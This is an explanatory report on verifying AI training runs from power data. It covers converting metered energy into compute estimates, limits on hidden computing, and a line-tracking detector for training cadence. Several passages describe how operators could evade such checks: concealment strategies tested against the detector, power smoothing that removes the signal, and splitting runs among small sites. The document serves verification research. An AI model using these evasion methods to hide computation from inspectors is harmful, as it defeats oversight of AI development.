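*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses hourly data from March to September 2021 for TX-Gaia, a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 448 older NVIDIA chips. Jobs longer than a day accounted for 70% of the chip-hours, so each start or finish shifted the load for a long time. The cluster also emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, which fits scheduled maintenance. An inspector who saw such a gap at a declared site should not assume that one run had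 ended and another had begun. The data cover only chip power, not cooling, and include an assumed 40 watts for each idle chip.

Operators also have engineering reasons to remove the dips, because large swings can damage grid equipment. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that gives chips extra arithmetic when their power use would otherwise drop. It could hold them at up to their full rated power, and it slowed the main job by less than 5%. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) simulates filling checkpoint dips with inference work that can wait. A flat record is therefore poor evidence that no training took place. Firefly's extra arithmetic also uses energy without advancing the training, so an inspector who estimates training computation from energy use could overestimate it.

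### Converting energy into computing

The estimate needs four inputs beyond the length of the run: the energy at the meter, the power each chip accounts for, and the chip's rated speed and utilization. For the example site, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Assume that cooling and other overheads add 30% to the servers' power. Dividing 216,000 MWh by 1.3 leaves about 166,000 MWh for the servers.
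2. Spread over 2,160 hours, that is an average of 77 MW.
3. At 1 kW for each H100 and its share of the server, 77 MW supplies about 77,000 chips.
4. At 40% of their rated 989 trillion operations a second, they perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

The earlier figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for the same site assumed that the chips reached half their rated speed. In one line, the calculation is:

C = 3,600 · (E ÷ p) · R · u

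C is the number of operations, E is the metered energy in kilowatt-hours, p is the power per chip including overheads in kilowatts (here 1.3), R is the rated speed in operations per second and u is the utilization. Because the formula does not include the length of the run, a megawatt-hour supports about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations on these assumptions whether the site uses it in one month or three. Monthly bills are therefore as good as recordings taken at short intervals for estimating the number of operations.

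Power per chip is the best measured of the unknowns. Newkirk and colleagues combined readings from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data from as many as 64 servers. Even the heaviest jobs averaged no more than 76% of the servers' rated 10.2 kW. Their fitted model predicted the power of training jobs with an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27 to 37% for methods that start from rated power. An inspector who used the rating would overestimate power per chip and so undercount the chips.

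Overheads vary more. The two data centers that Morrison and colleagues used added 10 to 20% to the power of the computing equipment, which would bring the total to about 1.1 kW per H100. Parshall assumes a 60% overhead for small hidden sites with ordinary air conditioning, which would raise the total to about 1.6 kW.

Newer chips do more work for each unit of energy, so it helps to count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Parshall gives ratings for two of NVIDIA's newer servers. The air-cooled DGX B200 is rated at 14.3 kW for about 18 H100-equivalents, and the liquid-cooled GB200 NVL4 at about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent. The table uses Parshall's assumption that both run at 80% of their rating, and adds 30% for overheads.

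| Assumption changed | Power per H100-equivalent, with overheads | H100-equivalents supplied by 100 MW | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (H100s, 40% utilization) | 1.3 kW | 77,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Efficient cooling | 1.1 kW | 91,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Inefficient cooling | 1.6 kW | 62,500 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% utilization | 1.3 kW | 77,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% utilization | 1.3 kW | 77,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
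| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 1.3 kW | 77,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| DGX B200 servers | 0.83 kW | 121,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200 NVL4 servers | 0.69 kW | 146,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

The errors can compound. GB200 servers at 60% utilization, using 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations on the same electricity, eleven times as many as H100s at 20%. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ operations would prohibit the GB200 run and permit the H100 run, even though their meter readings could be identical. Knowing which chips are at the site would remove much of this range, but utilization and number format would still be uncertain.

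Utilization is hard to infer from power records because power isn't proportional to it. In Newkirk and colleagues' model, power rises steeply at first as a chip gets more arithmetic to do, then levels off. By contrast, *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) cites measurements in which power rises faster than the rate of computing. The findings are compatible because the first concerns chips given lighter or heavier work, while the second concerns chips slowed by a cap on their power. If the load falls by 20%, an inspector can't tell from the meter whether the chips had lighter work or a power cap, and the loss of computing would differ between the two.

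The result also covers all the computing done at the site, which may include work on more than one model. Morrison and colleagues used 459 MWh on 813 development runs, including failed runs and small experiments, and 913 MWh on the final training of their models. If the example site split its energy the same way, about a third of the 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations would have gone into development. Work repeated after a fault would further reduce the share that went into final training.

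The conversion is therefore more useful for setting an upper limit on a run's computation than for measuring it. If the inspector assumes the most efficient chips in the table, 16-bit arithmetic and 100% utilization, the example site could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. On the same assumptions, a site that used a tenth of the energy could have performed at most 1.1 × 10²⁶.

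### How much computing could go unnoticed

Now suppose that the operator has declared some work and the inspector has confirmed that it ran. The remaining question is how much additional computing could fit within the same power record. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate a limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They start from a simple model of power:

P = rF + P₀

Total power draw is P = rF + P₀, where F is the rate of computing in operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as idle current and cooling. A meter measures only P. If a chip uses 100 watts for arithmetic, it could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, or 50 trillion at 2 picojoules. Both produce the same power record, so no analysis of the record alone can distinguish them.

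The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travel inside the machine and the voltage. In tests on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, one type of calculation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. The operator controls all these conditions, and a meter outside the chip does not measure them.

The paper expresses the remaining uncertainty as a number called β:

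β = largest hidden computing the record cannot exclude ÷ the machine's full capacity over the same period

A β of 0.1 means that the operator could have hidden work equal to a tenth of what the machine could do at full rated speed. β can exceed 1 because the capacity is measured for the declared kind of operation, and hidden work might use a faster kind. β is limited because the hidden work has to fit within both the energy that the declared work could plausibly have used and the machine time it left free. If confirmed work took up all the machine's time, β would be zero.

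With a trusted meter and a confirmed number format, the A100 measurements give a worst-case β of 1.16 when declared work takes up 42% of capacity, close to the 40% in the example. This is a cautious upper limit because it combines the least favorable value of every quantity, and perhaps no real workload could reach them all at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore also tested real workloads, and hid computing equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity in a run that used the same total energy as a run with no hidden work. The true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

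Further checks lower the upper limit. It falls to 0.34 if the inspector can rerun the declared work on trusted hardware and also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble one of two realistic AI calculations that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured, which use more energy than the cheapest possible operations. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip gives the lowest figure, 0.059. The first step is the hardest to put into practice. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves β at about 1, and the researchers say that no method of observing that speed is ready for use.

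At full rated speed, 77,000 H100s would perform 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 results applied to them, a β of 0.41 would allow 2.4 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, as many as in the whole declared run. Even a β of 0.059 would allow 3.5 × 10²⁵, more than three times the 10²⁵ limit in one of the draft agreements. This is only an illustration, since the paper does not extend its limit from one chip to a facility. The paper's readings also came from a counter on the chip, while a utility's meter includes cooling and power-conversion losses, which would make P₀ less certain and β larger.

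### Looking for sites that move together

Control-room telemetry covers many substations at once, so an inspector could look for a single run spread over several sites. One measure that could be used for this is the Synchronization Index, which Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) propose for grid reliability in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. Grid operators hold less generation in reserve when they assume that large loads vary independently, and that assumption fails when the loads of several data centers rise and fall together.

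The method takes one power reading a second from each of N substations and subtracts the average of the latest 30 seconds, which leaves the fast changes. It scales each site's changes to a common size and calculates how strongly every pair of sites varied together over 30 seconds. The results form a matrix, whose eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N divide the total variation among N independent patterns, with the largest first. The index is the share that belongs to the largest:

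SI = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

If three sites vary independently, each pattern accounts for a third of the variation and the index is 0.33. If they are perfectly correlated, one pattern accounts for all of it and the index is 1. When every pair among N sites has the same correlation ρ, the index equals (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N, so a correlation of 0.6 among three sites gives 0.73. A running total adds up how far the index exceeds its usual level, and an alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

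Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 39-point transmission network with three artificial data-center loads of 200 to 250 MW each. They divided the 800-second simulation into 770 overlapping windows and labeled 102 of them as synchronized. The alarm flagged 52.0% of the synchronized windows and 20.8% of the normal ones. Because normal windows were far more common, this produced about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones. The alarm detected five of the 13 separate episodes. Across all possible thresholds, the index had an AUC of 0.851, meaning that a randomly chosen synchronized window would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 85% of the time.

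Even this result probably overstates how well the method works. A window counted as synchronized if any two sites had a correlation above 0.6, and those correlations came from the same matrix as the index. With three properly scaled sites, a correlation of 0.6 between two of them means the index must be at least 0.53, which is above its normal median of 0.516. The test therefore measured how well two summaries of the same matrix agreed. A better test would have used the simulator's record of when the sites were synchronized.

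The normal median was well above 0.33 because all three sites had a similar 20-second cooling cycle. Real sites share weather, daily routines and grid disturbances, so they could also appear synchronized without sharing a training run.

### Whether the episodes last long enough

The 30-second windows are based on the assumption that the chips' communication phase, and therefore the synchronized episode, typically lasts 10 to 30 seconds. Most other evidence points to a much faster cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models training at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, a range taken from earlier work. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations at about one cycle per second. *EasyRider* describes drops every few seconds.

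Choukse and colleagues have the most direct evidence, since they used production data from a large training job. Most of the variation in its power was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. They write that drops in power can be as rare as once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. That gives the assumption some support, but this figure is the time between drops, and each drop could still be short.

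The simulation does not fit the assumption either. It ran at 0.3 iterations a second, so each iteration lasted about 3.3 seconds, too short to contain a 10-second communication phase. The labeled episodes had a median length of five seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe communication as a spike in power, whereas Choukse and colleagues found that it brings chips close to idle. This disagreement hardly affects the index, which responds to shared movement in either direction.

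A faster cycle would be a serious problem for one-second telemetry. If the chips complete one cycle a second, each reading catches a single point in the cycle, so the readings can look flat or drift slowly when the real load does neither. Substations may also take readings at slightly different moments, so two sites in perfect step could appear unrelated because one was read at the top of the cycle and the other at the bottom. Training methods that exchange results between sites only occasionally would produce even less of a shared pattern for the index to measure.

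The same idea should work better for slower events. If three sites stopped together and restarted ten minutes later, telemetry would contain hundreds of readings from the stop, and the 15-minute meter readings would fall at all three sites in the same interval. Calculating the index for such events would require windows much longer than 30 seconds. A single shared stop could also result from a grid fault, as on Dominion's network in July 2026, so an inspector would need several shared stops at times when the grid operator had logged no disturbance.

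## Telling training from other computing in fast power recordings

Billing records can show when a training run took place but can't distinguish it from inference. The difference is clearer in second-by-second power use. A large training run makes a site's power rise and fall with each training iteration, and most inference has no such rhythm. In simulations, a detector that looks for this rhythm identified at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power readings and wrongly flagged 1% of inference recordings. The detector needs at least two readings a second. It also works only if the rhythm is visible at the meter, and some operators now smooth out their power use to protect the grid.

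### Why synchronized training makes power pulse

In each iteration of a training run, every chip first uses its share of a batch of data to calculate how the weights should change. Choukse and colleagues report that a chip draws close to its rated power during this compute phase.

Each chip has processed only part of the batch, so the chips must then exchange and average their proposed changes. No chip can start the next iteration until this communication phase ends. Meanwhile, the arithmetic circuits have little to do, and the chip's power can fall almost to its idle level. Software can overlap some of the communication with computing, but most training jobs still pause at the end of each iteration.

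The pulse from training is visible at the meter because all the chips pause together. If each of the 75,000 chips at the 100 MW example site swings by 300 watts in unison, the site's load swings by 22.5 MW. If the chips swing at random moments instead, most of the rises and falls cancel, and the total varies by roughly 300 watts times the square root of 75,000, or 80 kW. Inference is usually closer to the random case. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) notes that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers, which produce smaller swings.

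Estimates of the power swing from training vary. In *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) assume that an H100 drops from 700 watts to 100 watts. After accounting for power-supply losses, they calculate a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips, which scales to 50 MW at the example site. They treat this as an upper limit because real chips stay somewhat above idle and change power more gradually.

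### A model of the pulse

Ko and Zhu use a smaller drop in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, which has the model of training power that the detector's tests rely on. The length of one iteration is:

T = 1 ÷ (f₀ · (1 + ξ))

T is in seconds, and f₀ is the run's usual cadence in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. ξ is a small random number, redrawn for each iteration, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has three main parameters:

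- f₀ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz and stays fixed for a given run, so an iteration typically takes between 0.67 and 2 seconds.
- The compute phase takes up 55 to 80% of each iteration.
- Power is on average 30% lower in the communication phase.

Both power levels also vary a little at random. If the example site ran at 1 Hz with a 70% compute phase, its servers would draw about 77 MW for 0.7 seconds and then about 54 MW for 0.3 seconds. The model treats fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) the same way, but with a cadence of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and a drop of about 80%. The two cadence ranges overlap, so an inspector could not always tell from the cadence alone whether a site was training a new model or adapting an old one.

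Ko and Zhu took these values from published studies of chips and servers because they had no measurements from a whole AI data center. They checked the output against public power traces, which had a similar shape but different dominant frequencies. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta also told them that the patterns matched their experience. These checks support the general shape of the pulse reasonably well, but support the exact range of cadences much less.

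There is also evidence that grid instruments register such oscillations. Ko and Zhu based their range partly on the grid-monitoring reports mentioned earlier, and Choukse and colleagues write that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), NERC's May 2026 alert lists AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations on the high-voltage grid.

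Some recorded oscillations are much too fast to come from training iterations. *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads* (2026) cites a study of a 14.7 Hz oscillation from a data center and another of 23 Hz oscillations from large electronic loads. So an inspector should not assume that every oscillation at a data center comes from training iterations.

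Oscillations can also travel far. In 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida produced a 200 MW oscillation at 0.25 Hz, and Chaudhary and colleagues report that it reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. But the network changes the signal. In Ko and Zhu's simulation of seven large data centers on a western North American network, changes in grid frequency closely followed the data centers' demand for oscillations near 1 Hz, but the network's own resonances dominated at lower frequencies. Power readings from the site's own connection avoid this distortion.

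### How fast a recorder has to be

A recorder needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a regular pulse. Suppose a training run has a cadence of 0.9 Hz and the recorder takes one reading a second. Each reading comes nine-tenths of a cycle after the previous one, so it catches a slightly earlier point in the cycle. Together, the readings trace a false slow wave, called an alias, that repeats every ten seconds. A cadence of 1.1 Hz would also produce a ten-second wave, and an inspector could easily mistake either wave for a change in cooling.

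Averaging causes a different problem. If a meter reports average power over exactly one second and the pulse repeats once a second, every average covers one full cycle, and the pulse disappears. The share of a pulse that remains after averaging is:

share = |sin(π · f · τ) ÷ (π · f · τ)|

Here f is the pulse's frequency in hertz and τ is the length of the averaging window in seconds. The table gives the result for a cadence of 0.9 Hz.

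| Record | Averaging window | Share of the pulse remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary billing record | 15 minutes | At most 0.04% |
| Billing meter set to log every minute | 1 minute | At most 0.6% |
| One average a second | 1 second | 11% |
| Two averages a second | 0.5 seconds | 70% |
| Ten averages a second | 0.1 seconds | 99% |

At the example site, with a 30% drop, the pulse's main component would swing about 12 MW above and below the average. In 15-minute readings, less than 5 kW of that swing would remain, well below the 20 kW of scatter estimated earlier for a good meter. With only one reading for every 810 iterations, no analysis could recover the cadence.

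Control-room telemetry may avoid the averaging problem, but one reading every few seconds is too slow to capture power cycles near 1 Hz. It could capture much slower cycles. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a chip's power cycling at about 0.05 Hz during training, or once every 20 seconds. A system that polled every four seconds and kept every reading would have five readings per cycle.

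Synchrophasor units are easily fast enough. At 30 to 60 reports a second, they would give 20 to 120 readings for each iteration in Ko and Zhu's range. Many modern fault recorders also record continuously, and those recordings would work too. If a site has such an instrument and somebody kept the data, an inspector can look for the cadence months later.

### The line-tracking detector

Kimpson, Baker and Graham, who derived the β limit on hidden computing, published a detector for this pulse in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). They consider a facility whose owner has declared that it runs inference. An inspector who owns a meter at the facility's power input wants to know whether a large training run has replaced the declared work.

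They simulated five-minute recordings of both cases, with 20 readings a second. In every recording, four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share a tenth of the peak power. The rest goes to one large training run in the training recordings and to inference in the others.

Ko and Zhu had not modeled inference, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham built their own model of it. In their model, inference power fluctuates at random across frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, with short bursts when the chips process new requests. They deliberately made it noisy, and it varies more than training power does in the frequency range the detector searches. An inspector therefore could not tell the two apart by measuring how much the power varies. But the variation in training power is concentrated at one frequency, which produces a narrow peak, or line, in the spectrum.

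A simple test would look for a peak at one fixed frequency. This could work well if the iteration period stays stable throughout a run, as Chaudhary and colleagues assume, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham point to evidence that it drifts. Each iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a slow random drift to Ko and Zhu's model and designed the detector to follow the peak as its frequency changes, using a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

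The detector works in five steps:

1. Subtract the average power from the recording, then cut it into 36 frames. Each frame lasts 16 seconds and overlaps the next by half.
2. Calculate how much each frame varies at each frequency, in steps of 0.0625 Hz. Keep the 23 steps between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each of the 23 values by the frame's median value and take the natural logarithm. The result, L, measures how far a frequency stands out from the rest of its frame.
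4. Find the best path through the frames. A path consists of one frequency per frame. Its score is the sum of its L values, minus a penalty for each change of frequency.
5. Divide the score by the number of frames, and report training if the result exceeds a threshold.

In one line, the score is:

V = (1 ÷ N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ · Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's frequency step in frame j, and "max" means the highest value over all possible paths. λ is the penalty for moving by one step, which the researchers set to 1. Because L is a logarithm, a one-step move offsets its penalty within a single frame if the new frequency has at least 2.7 times the power of the old one. The best path can therefore follow a bright line as it drifts, but it gains little by jumping between random peaks.

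There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the detector its name in the paper, works through the recording one frame at a time, keeping only the best path to each frequency. It can drop the others because a worse path to the same point can never lead to the best overall path. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons for a five-minute recording and still finds the exact best path.

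The algorithm returns a best path even when there is no training, because random noise always has some peaks to join up. In one simulated inference recording, the best path scored 0.73. The researchers set the threshold, about 0.91, so that only 1% of simulated inference recordings would exceed it.

### How well it works, and with what meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested 200 recordings of each kind at each level of drift. The detector found all the training runs when the standard deviation of the cadence drift was up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A test for a peak at a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz.

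They also built a benchmark that used the exact average spectra of the simulated training and inference. It found every run at every level of drift. No real inspector would have those spectra, but the detector fell at most four percentage points short of the benchmark on the same readings.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 200 inference recordings. At most two exceeded the threshold, and two out of 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Even at a true rate of 1%, continuous monitoring of a site that runs only inference would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. An inspector would need to combine the evidence from many windows before accusing an operator.

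The detector's meter requirements are modest. It found nearly all the runs at two or more readings a second, but only 33% at one a second, and it failed completely at one every two seconds. At 20 readings a second, it found 94% of runs when each reading was an average over half a second, but only 32% when the average covered a full second. Ordinary meter noise has little effect because the workloads vary far more. A constant error has even less because the detector first subtracts the average.

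The detector still works for a cadence between 1 and 1.5 Hz at two readings a second, although the rule given earlier requires more. Aliasing makes a cadence of 1.3 Hz, for example, appear as a line at 0.7 Hz, which is inside the search range. The inspector gets the wrong frequency but still learns that there is a line. However, many instruments, unlike the simulated meter, have an anti-alias filter that removes such fast variations before sampling. With a sharp filter, an inspector would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range, so it would be safer to specify at least four.

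Detection also depends on the site's power equipment. If the equipment strongly suppresses variations near the cadence, less of the pulse reaches the meter. In the worst cases in this part of the study, the detector found only 45 to 63% of the runs.

### Operators who conceal training

Some operators would try to hide a training run from the detector. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested eight concealment strategies, assuming the operator knew exactly how the detector worked but could not tamper with the meter. Most failed, but the most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

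A real run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can add up the evidence. The researchers compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated inference windows and converted the result into a factor:

e = 1 ÷ (2 · √p)

Here p is roughly the share of inference windows that scored at least as high. A typical inference window, with p = 0.5, gives a factor of 0.71, and a window that outscores all 5,000 inference windows gives about 35. The inspector multiplies the factors together as windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An undisguised training run could set off the alarm after two windows, or ten minutes. Three of 2,000 simulated days of honest inference produced a false alarm.

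Against the most effective concealment, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Almost all the remaining runs would probably have gone undetected however long the inspector watched, because their windows looked too much like inference for the evidence to build up.

Concealment also increased the computing needed to reach the same model quality, by 93% with the most effective strategy and by 267% with another, which the test always detected within six hours. Tuning the training settings reduced the 93% increase to 81%. At the example site, a 93% increase would lengthen a 90-day run to 174 days on the same chips and bring its energy use to about 417,000 MWh, and the billing meter would record the extra energy.

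The researchers measured these penalties by training a model with 30 million parameters (the adjustable weights) on one A100 chip. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and the researchers say they don't know whether the penalty would be similar at that scale. They also tested only the strategies they had thought of, so the 87% is best read as a result against known methods. A well-resourced state might find better ones.

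### Objections to the evidence

The most obvious weakness is that all the recordings are synthetic. The simulated delivery path normally passes the chips' power to the meter unchanged, whereas a real site has transformers, power supplies and cooling equipment in between. Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge this and plan to test the method on a real group of chips with an external meter. They could not use their measurements from a single A100 as a substitute, because a single chip does not have to wait for others and its power varied by only about 0.4% at the cadence.

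The inference half of the simulation is less certain than the training half. Published measurements give some support to Ko and Zhu's pulse, but nobody has compared the inference model with measured traces. If real inference is smoother, as Bashir and colleagues describe it, training would be easier to detect than in the tests. If some inference is regular, the detector would raise more false alarms. The researchers suggest setting the threshold from a facility's own recordings, taken when the inspector knows that no training is running. This is sensible for future monitoring, but an inspector investigating a past run may have no such recordings.

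Better evidence comes from real hardware, measured much closer to the chip. For example, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe on one chip's power supply to flag at least 99.9% of training windows. Such a probe sits inside the data center, so a utility would not hold its recordings.

A second objection is that the detector finds a regular schedule, whatever the computing is for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this with five simulated loads that trained no model, including:

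- a non-AI calculation that repeats in a similar cycle
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals
- a power-management circuit that switches back and forth

Here the inspector also had three decision rules that combined several measurements or examined the shape of the waveform. Each rule still flagged all five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings. Real inference can be periodic too. A large batch of model evaluations, or a group of servers that only process incoming prompts, may repeat the same steps in unison.

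The researchers propose keeping a list of each facility's known spectral lines that don't come from training, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. That requires enough access to study the site's hardware. Lines from individual chips should also matter less at a large site. A real A100's power management produced a line at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz. Across 75,000 chips with independent controllers, such lines would partly cancel, so their combined signal would grow with the square root of the number of chips, while a training pulse would grow in proportion to that number.

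Other industrial loads can also pulse. Krajacic and colleagues mention arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators, which could cause false alarms if they shared the recorder's line with the data center.

An alarm is therefore a good reason to question the operator. If the site declared only inference, the operator should be able to name the job that produced the rhythm and provide its logs. The alarm does not prove a violation, particularly if the agreement permits fine-tuning or small training runs, which also produce lines. The detector does not measure how much computing produced a line. To estimate that, the inspector would have to go back to energy totals, with the wide uncertainty already described.

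The method also covers only synchronized training within its search range. In a side test of a loosely synchronized run, the three decision rules caught 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings. Fully unsynchronized training has no common cadence to find. Choukse and colleagues say it has generally had drawbacks in accuracy, but they urge developers to explore less synchronized methods to protect the grid. Progress on those methods would weaken the detector even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

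The detector may also miss slow runs, because its search range does not go below 0.3 Hz, or one iteration every 3.3 seconds. Chaudhary and colleagues put production iterations at one to ten seconds, and Krajacic and colleagues describe swings as slow as 0.05 Hz. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say an inspector could extend the range downward by using longer frames. This might not always be necessary, because a sharp-edged pulse also has weaker components at multiples of its cadence. A run at 0.2 Hz would have components at 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, which the detector might pick up, but the tests did not include runs that slow.

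### Power smoothing

Limits that protect the grid may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. A load that pulses at one of the grid's natural frequencies can build up a damaging oscillation. Choukse and colleagues explain that long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, and that the shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies of about 7 Hz and above. A utility may therefore limit how much a data center's load fluctuates at frequencies between, for example, 0.1 and 20 Hz. That range includes the detector's entire search range, so a site that obeys the limit may remove the signal the inspector needs.

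Operators can smooth the load in three ways. They can give the chips extra arithmetic during the communication phase, as Choukse and colleagues did with Firefly. They can use chips with a built-in minimum power level, which on NVIDIA's GB200 can be as high as 90% of the chip's rating. In a simulation based on a real training job, this minimum increased energy use by 10.5%. They can also store energy in batteries or capacitors, which charge during the communication phase and discharge during the compute phase.

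The strongest field evidence comes from Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. At a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips, they ran extra arithmetic that could draw nearly 800 watts per chip and backed off when it interfered with training. They report that this "completely mitigated" the pulses from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. They give no figure for any small pulse that remained, and a line detector can find one too faint to notice on a graph. Still, an ordinary engineering measure removed the visible pulse at a real site larger than the 100 MW example.

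Smoothing is also becoming a standard product. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine a power cap, energy storage and a mode in which chips burn power to hold the load up. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* reports that Oracle's cloud business uses a software method, partly because the built-in features of some newer NVIDIA racks last only one to two years, depending on use. A site may therefore have a good reason for a flat load, so an inspector shouldn't treat the lack of a cadence as evidence either way.

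Some smoothing methods leave part of the pulse. Even with the GB200's power floor at its highest setting, each chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of its rating, because short peaks can reach 110%. According to Choukse and colleagues, a 100 MW job therefore could not keep its swings within a utility limit of 10 MW using the power floor alone. An inspector might still detect the cadence at a site that relied only on this method. However, Choukse and colleagues recommend adding energy storage, which would remove more of the pulse.

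Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not model a store large enough to flatten the load, but they suggest that an inspector could place a second meter between the store and the chips, where the power still pulses. A meter on the store itself would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to keep the load flat. If the site has one large battery near its grid connection, one extra meter could be enough.

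A second meter is less practical when the storage is inside the racks, where Choukse and colleagues recommend putting it. Meta's racks hold 36 chips each, so a cluster of 83,000 chips has about 2,300 racks. The inspector would have to meter a sample of them from the inside, close to the servers, and would need the operator's cooperation to do so. A second meter also doesn't solve the problem of extra arithmetic, because the chips then really do draw steady power, and a meter of the same kind would record a flat load wherever it was placed.

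| Smoothing method | Where it acts | Could a second power meter recover the pulse? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra arithmetic | On the chips | No |
| Minimum power level | On the chips | No, but part of the pulse may remain |
| Storage in the racks | Between the rack's power input and its servers | Yes, if the meter is inside the rack |
| Storage for the whole site | Near the grid connection | Yes, with a meter behind the store or on it |

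A second meter also has no data from before it was installed. For a past run, the inspector has only whatever a recorder at the grid connection captured, after any smoothing. The recorders in NERC's draft standard would have the same limitation.

Smoothing does much less to hide the slower events in a billing record. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more, which is enough to remove a one-second pulse but not to hide a ten-minute restart. Choukse and colleagues say that storing enough energy to cover the start and end of a job would be very expensive and might not be worthwhile, because these events are rare. A site's 15-minute readings could therefore still show a job's start date, end date and a dozen outages, even if its fast recordings show no cadence.

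## Finding undeclared computing from grid and meter data

An inspector looking for undeclared computing has no site to start from, and in the United States would have to search among almost 22 million commercial and industrial meters. Parshall found that a small training site with its own meter is usually easy to pick out from grid and meter data, because it draws a lot of power around the clock. A site behind a larger customer's meter is harder to pick out, so the inspector has to rely on random visits. Under favorable assumptions, about 2,650 visits a year would very probably expose a large training run split among such sites. Under less favorable assumptions, it would take about 10,000.

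### Why training might be split among small sites

Large data centers are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centers in satellite images that found every facility above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A developer who wants to avoid notice therefore has a reason to split a training run among many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for splitting a run to stay under a regulator's threshold.

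Newer training methods such as DiLoCo make it practical to train a model across several sites, because the sites exchange results only occasionally. The sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet needed to exchange results only once every 38 minutes.

The strictest proposed limit on unregistered sites comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the amount on 16 H100s), would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. They chose 16 because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 would take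 about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. They concede that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they consider power monitoring useful only for clusters of about 10,000 chips or more.

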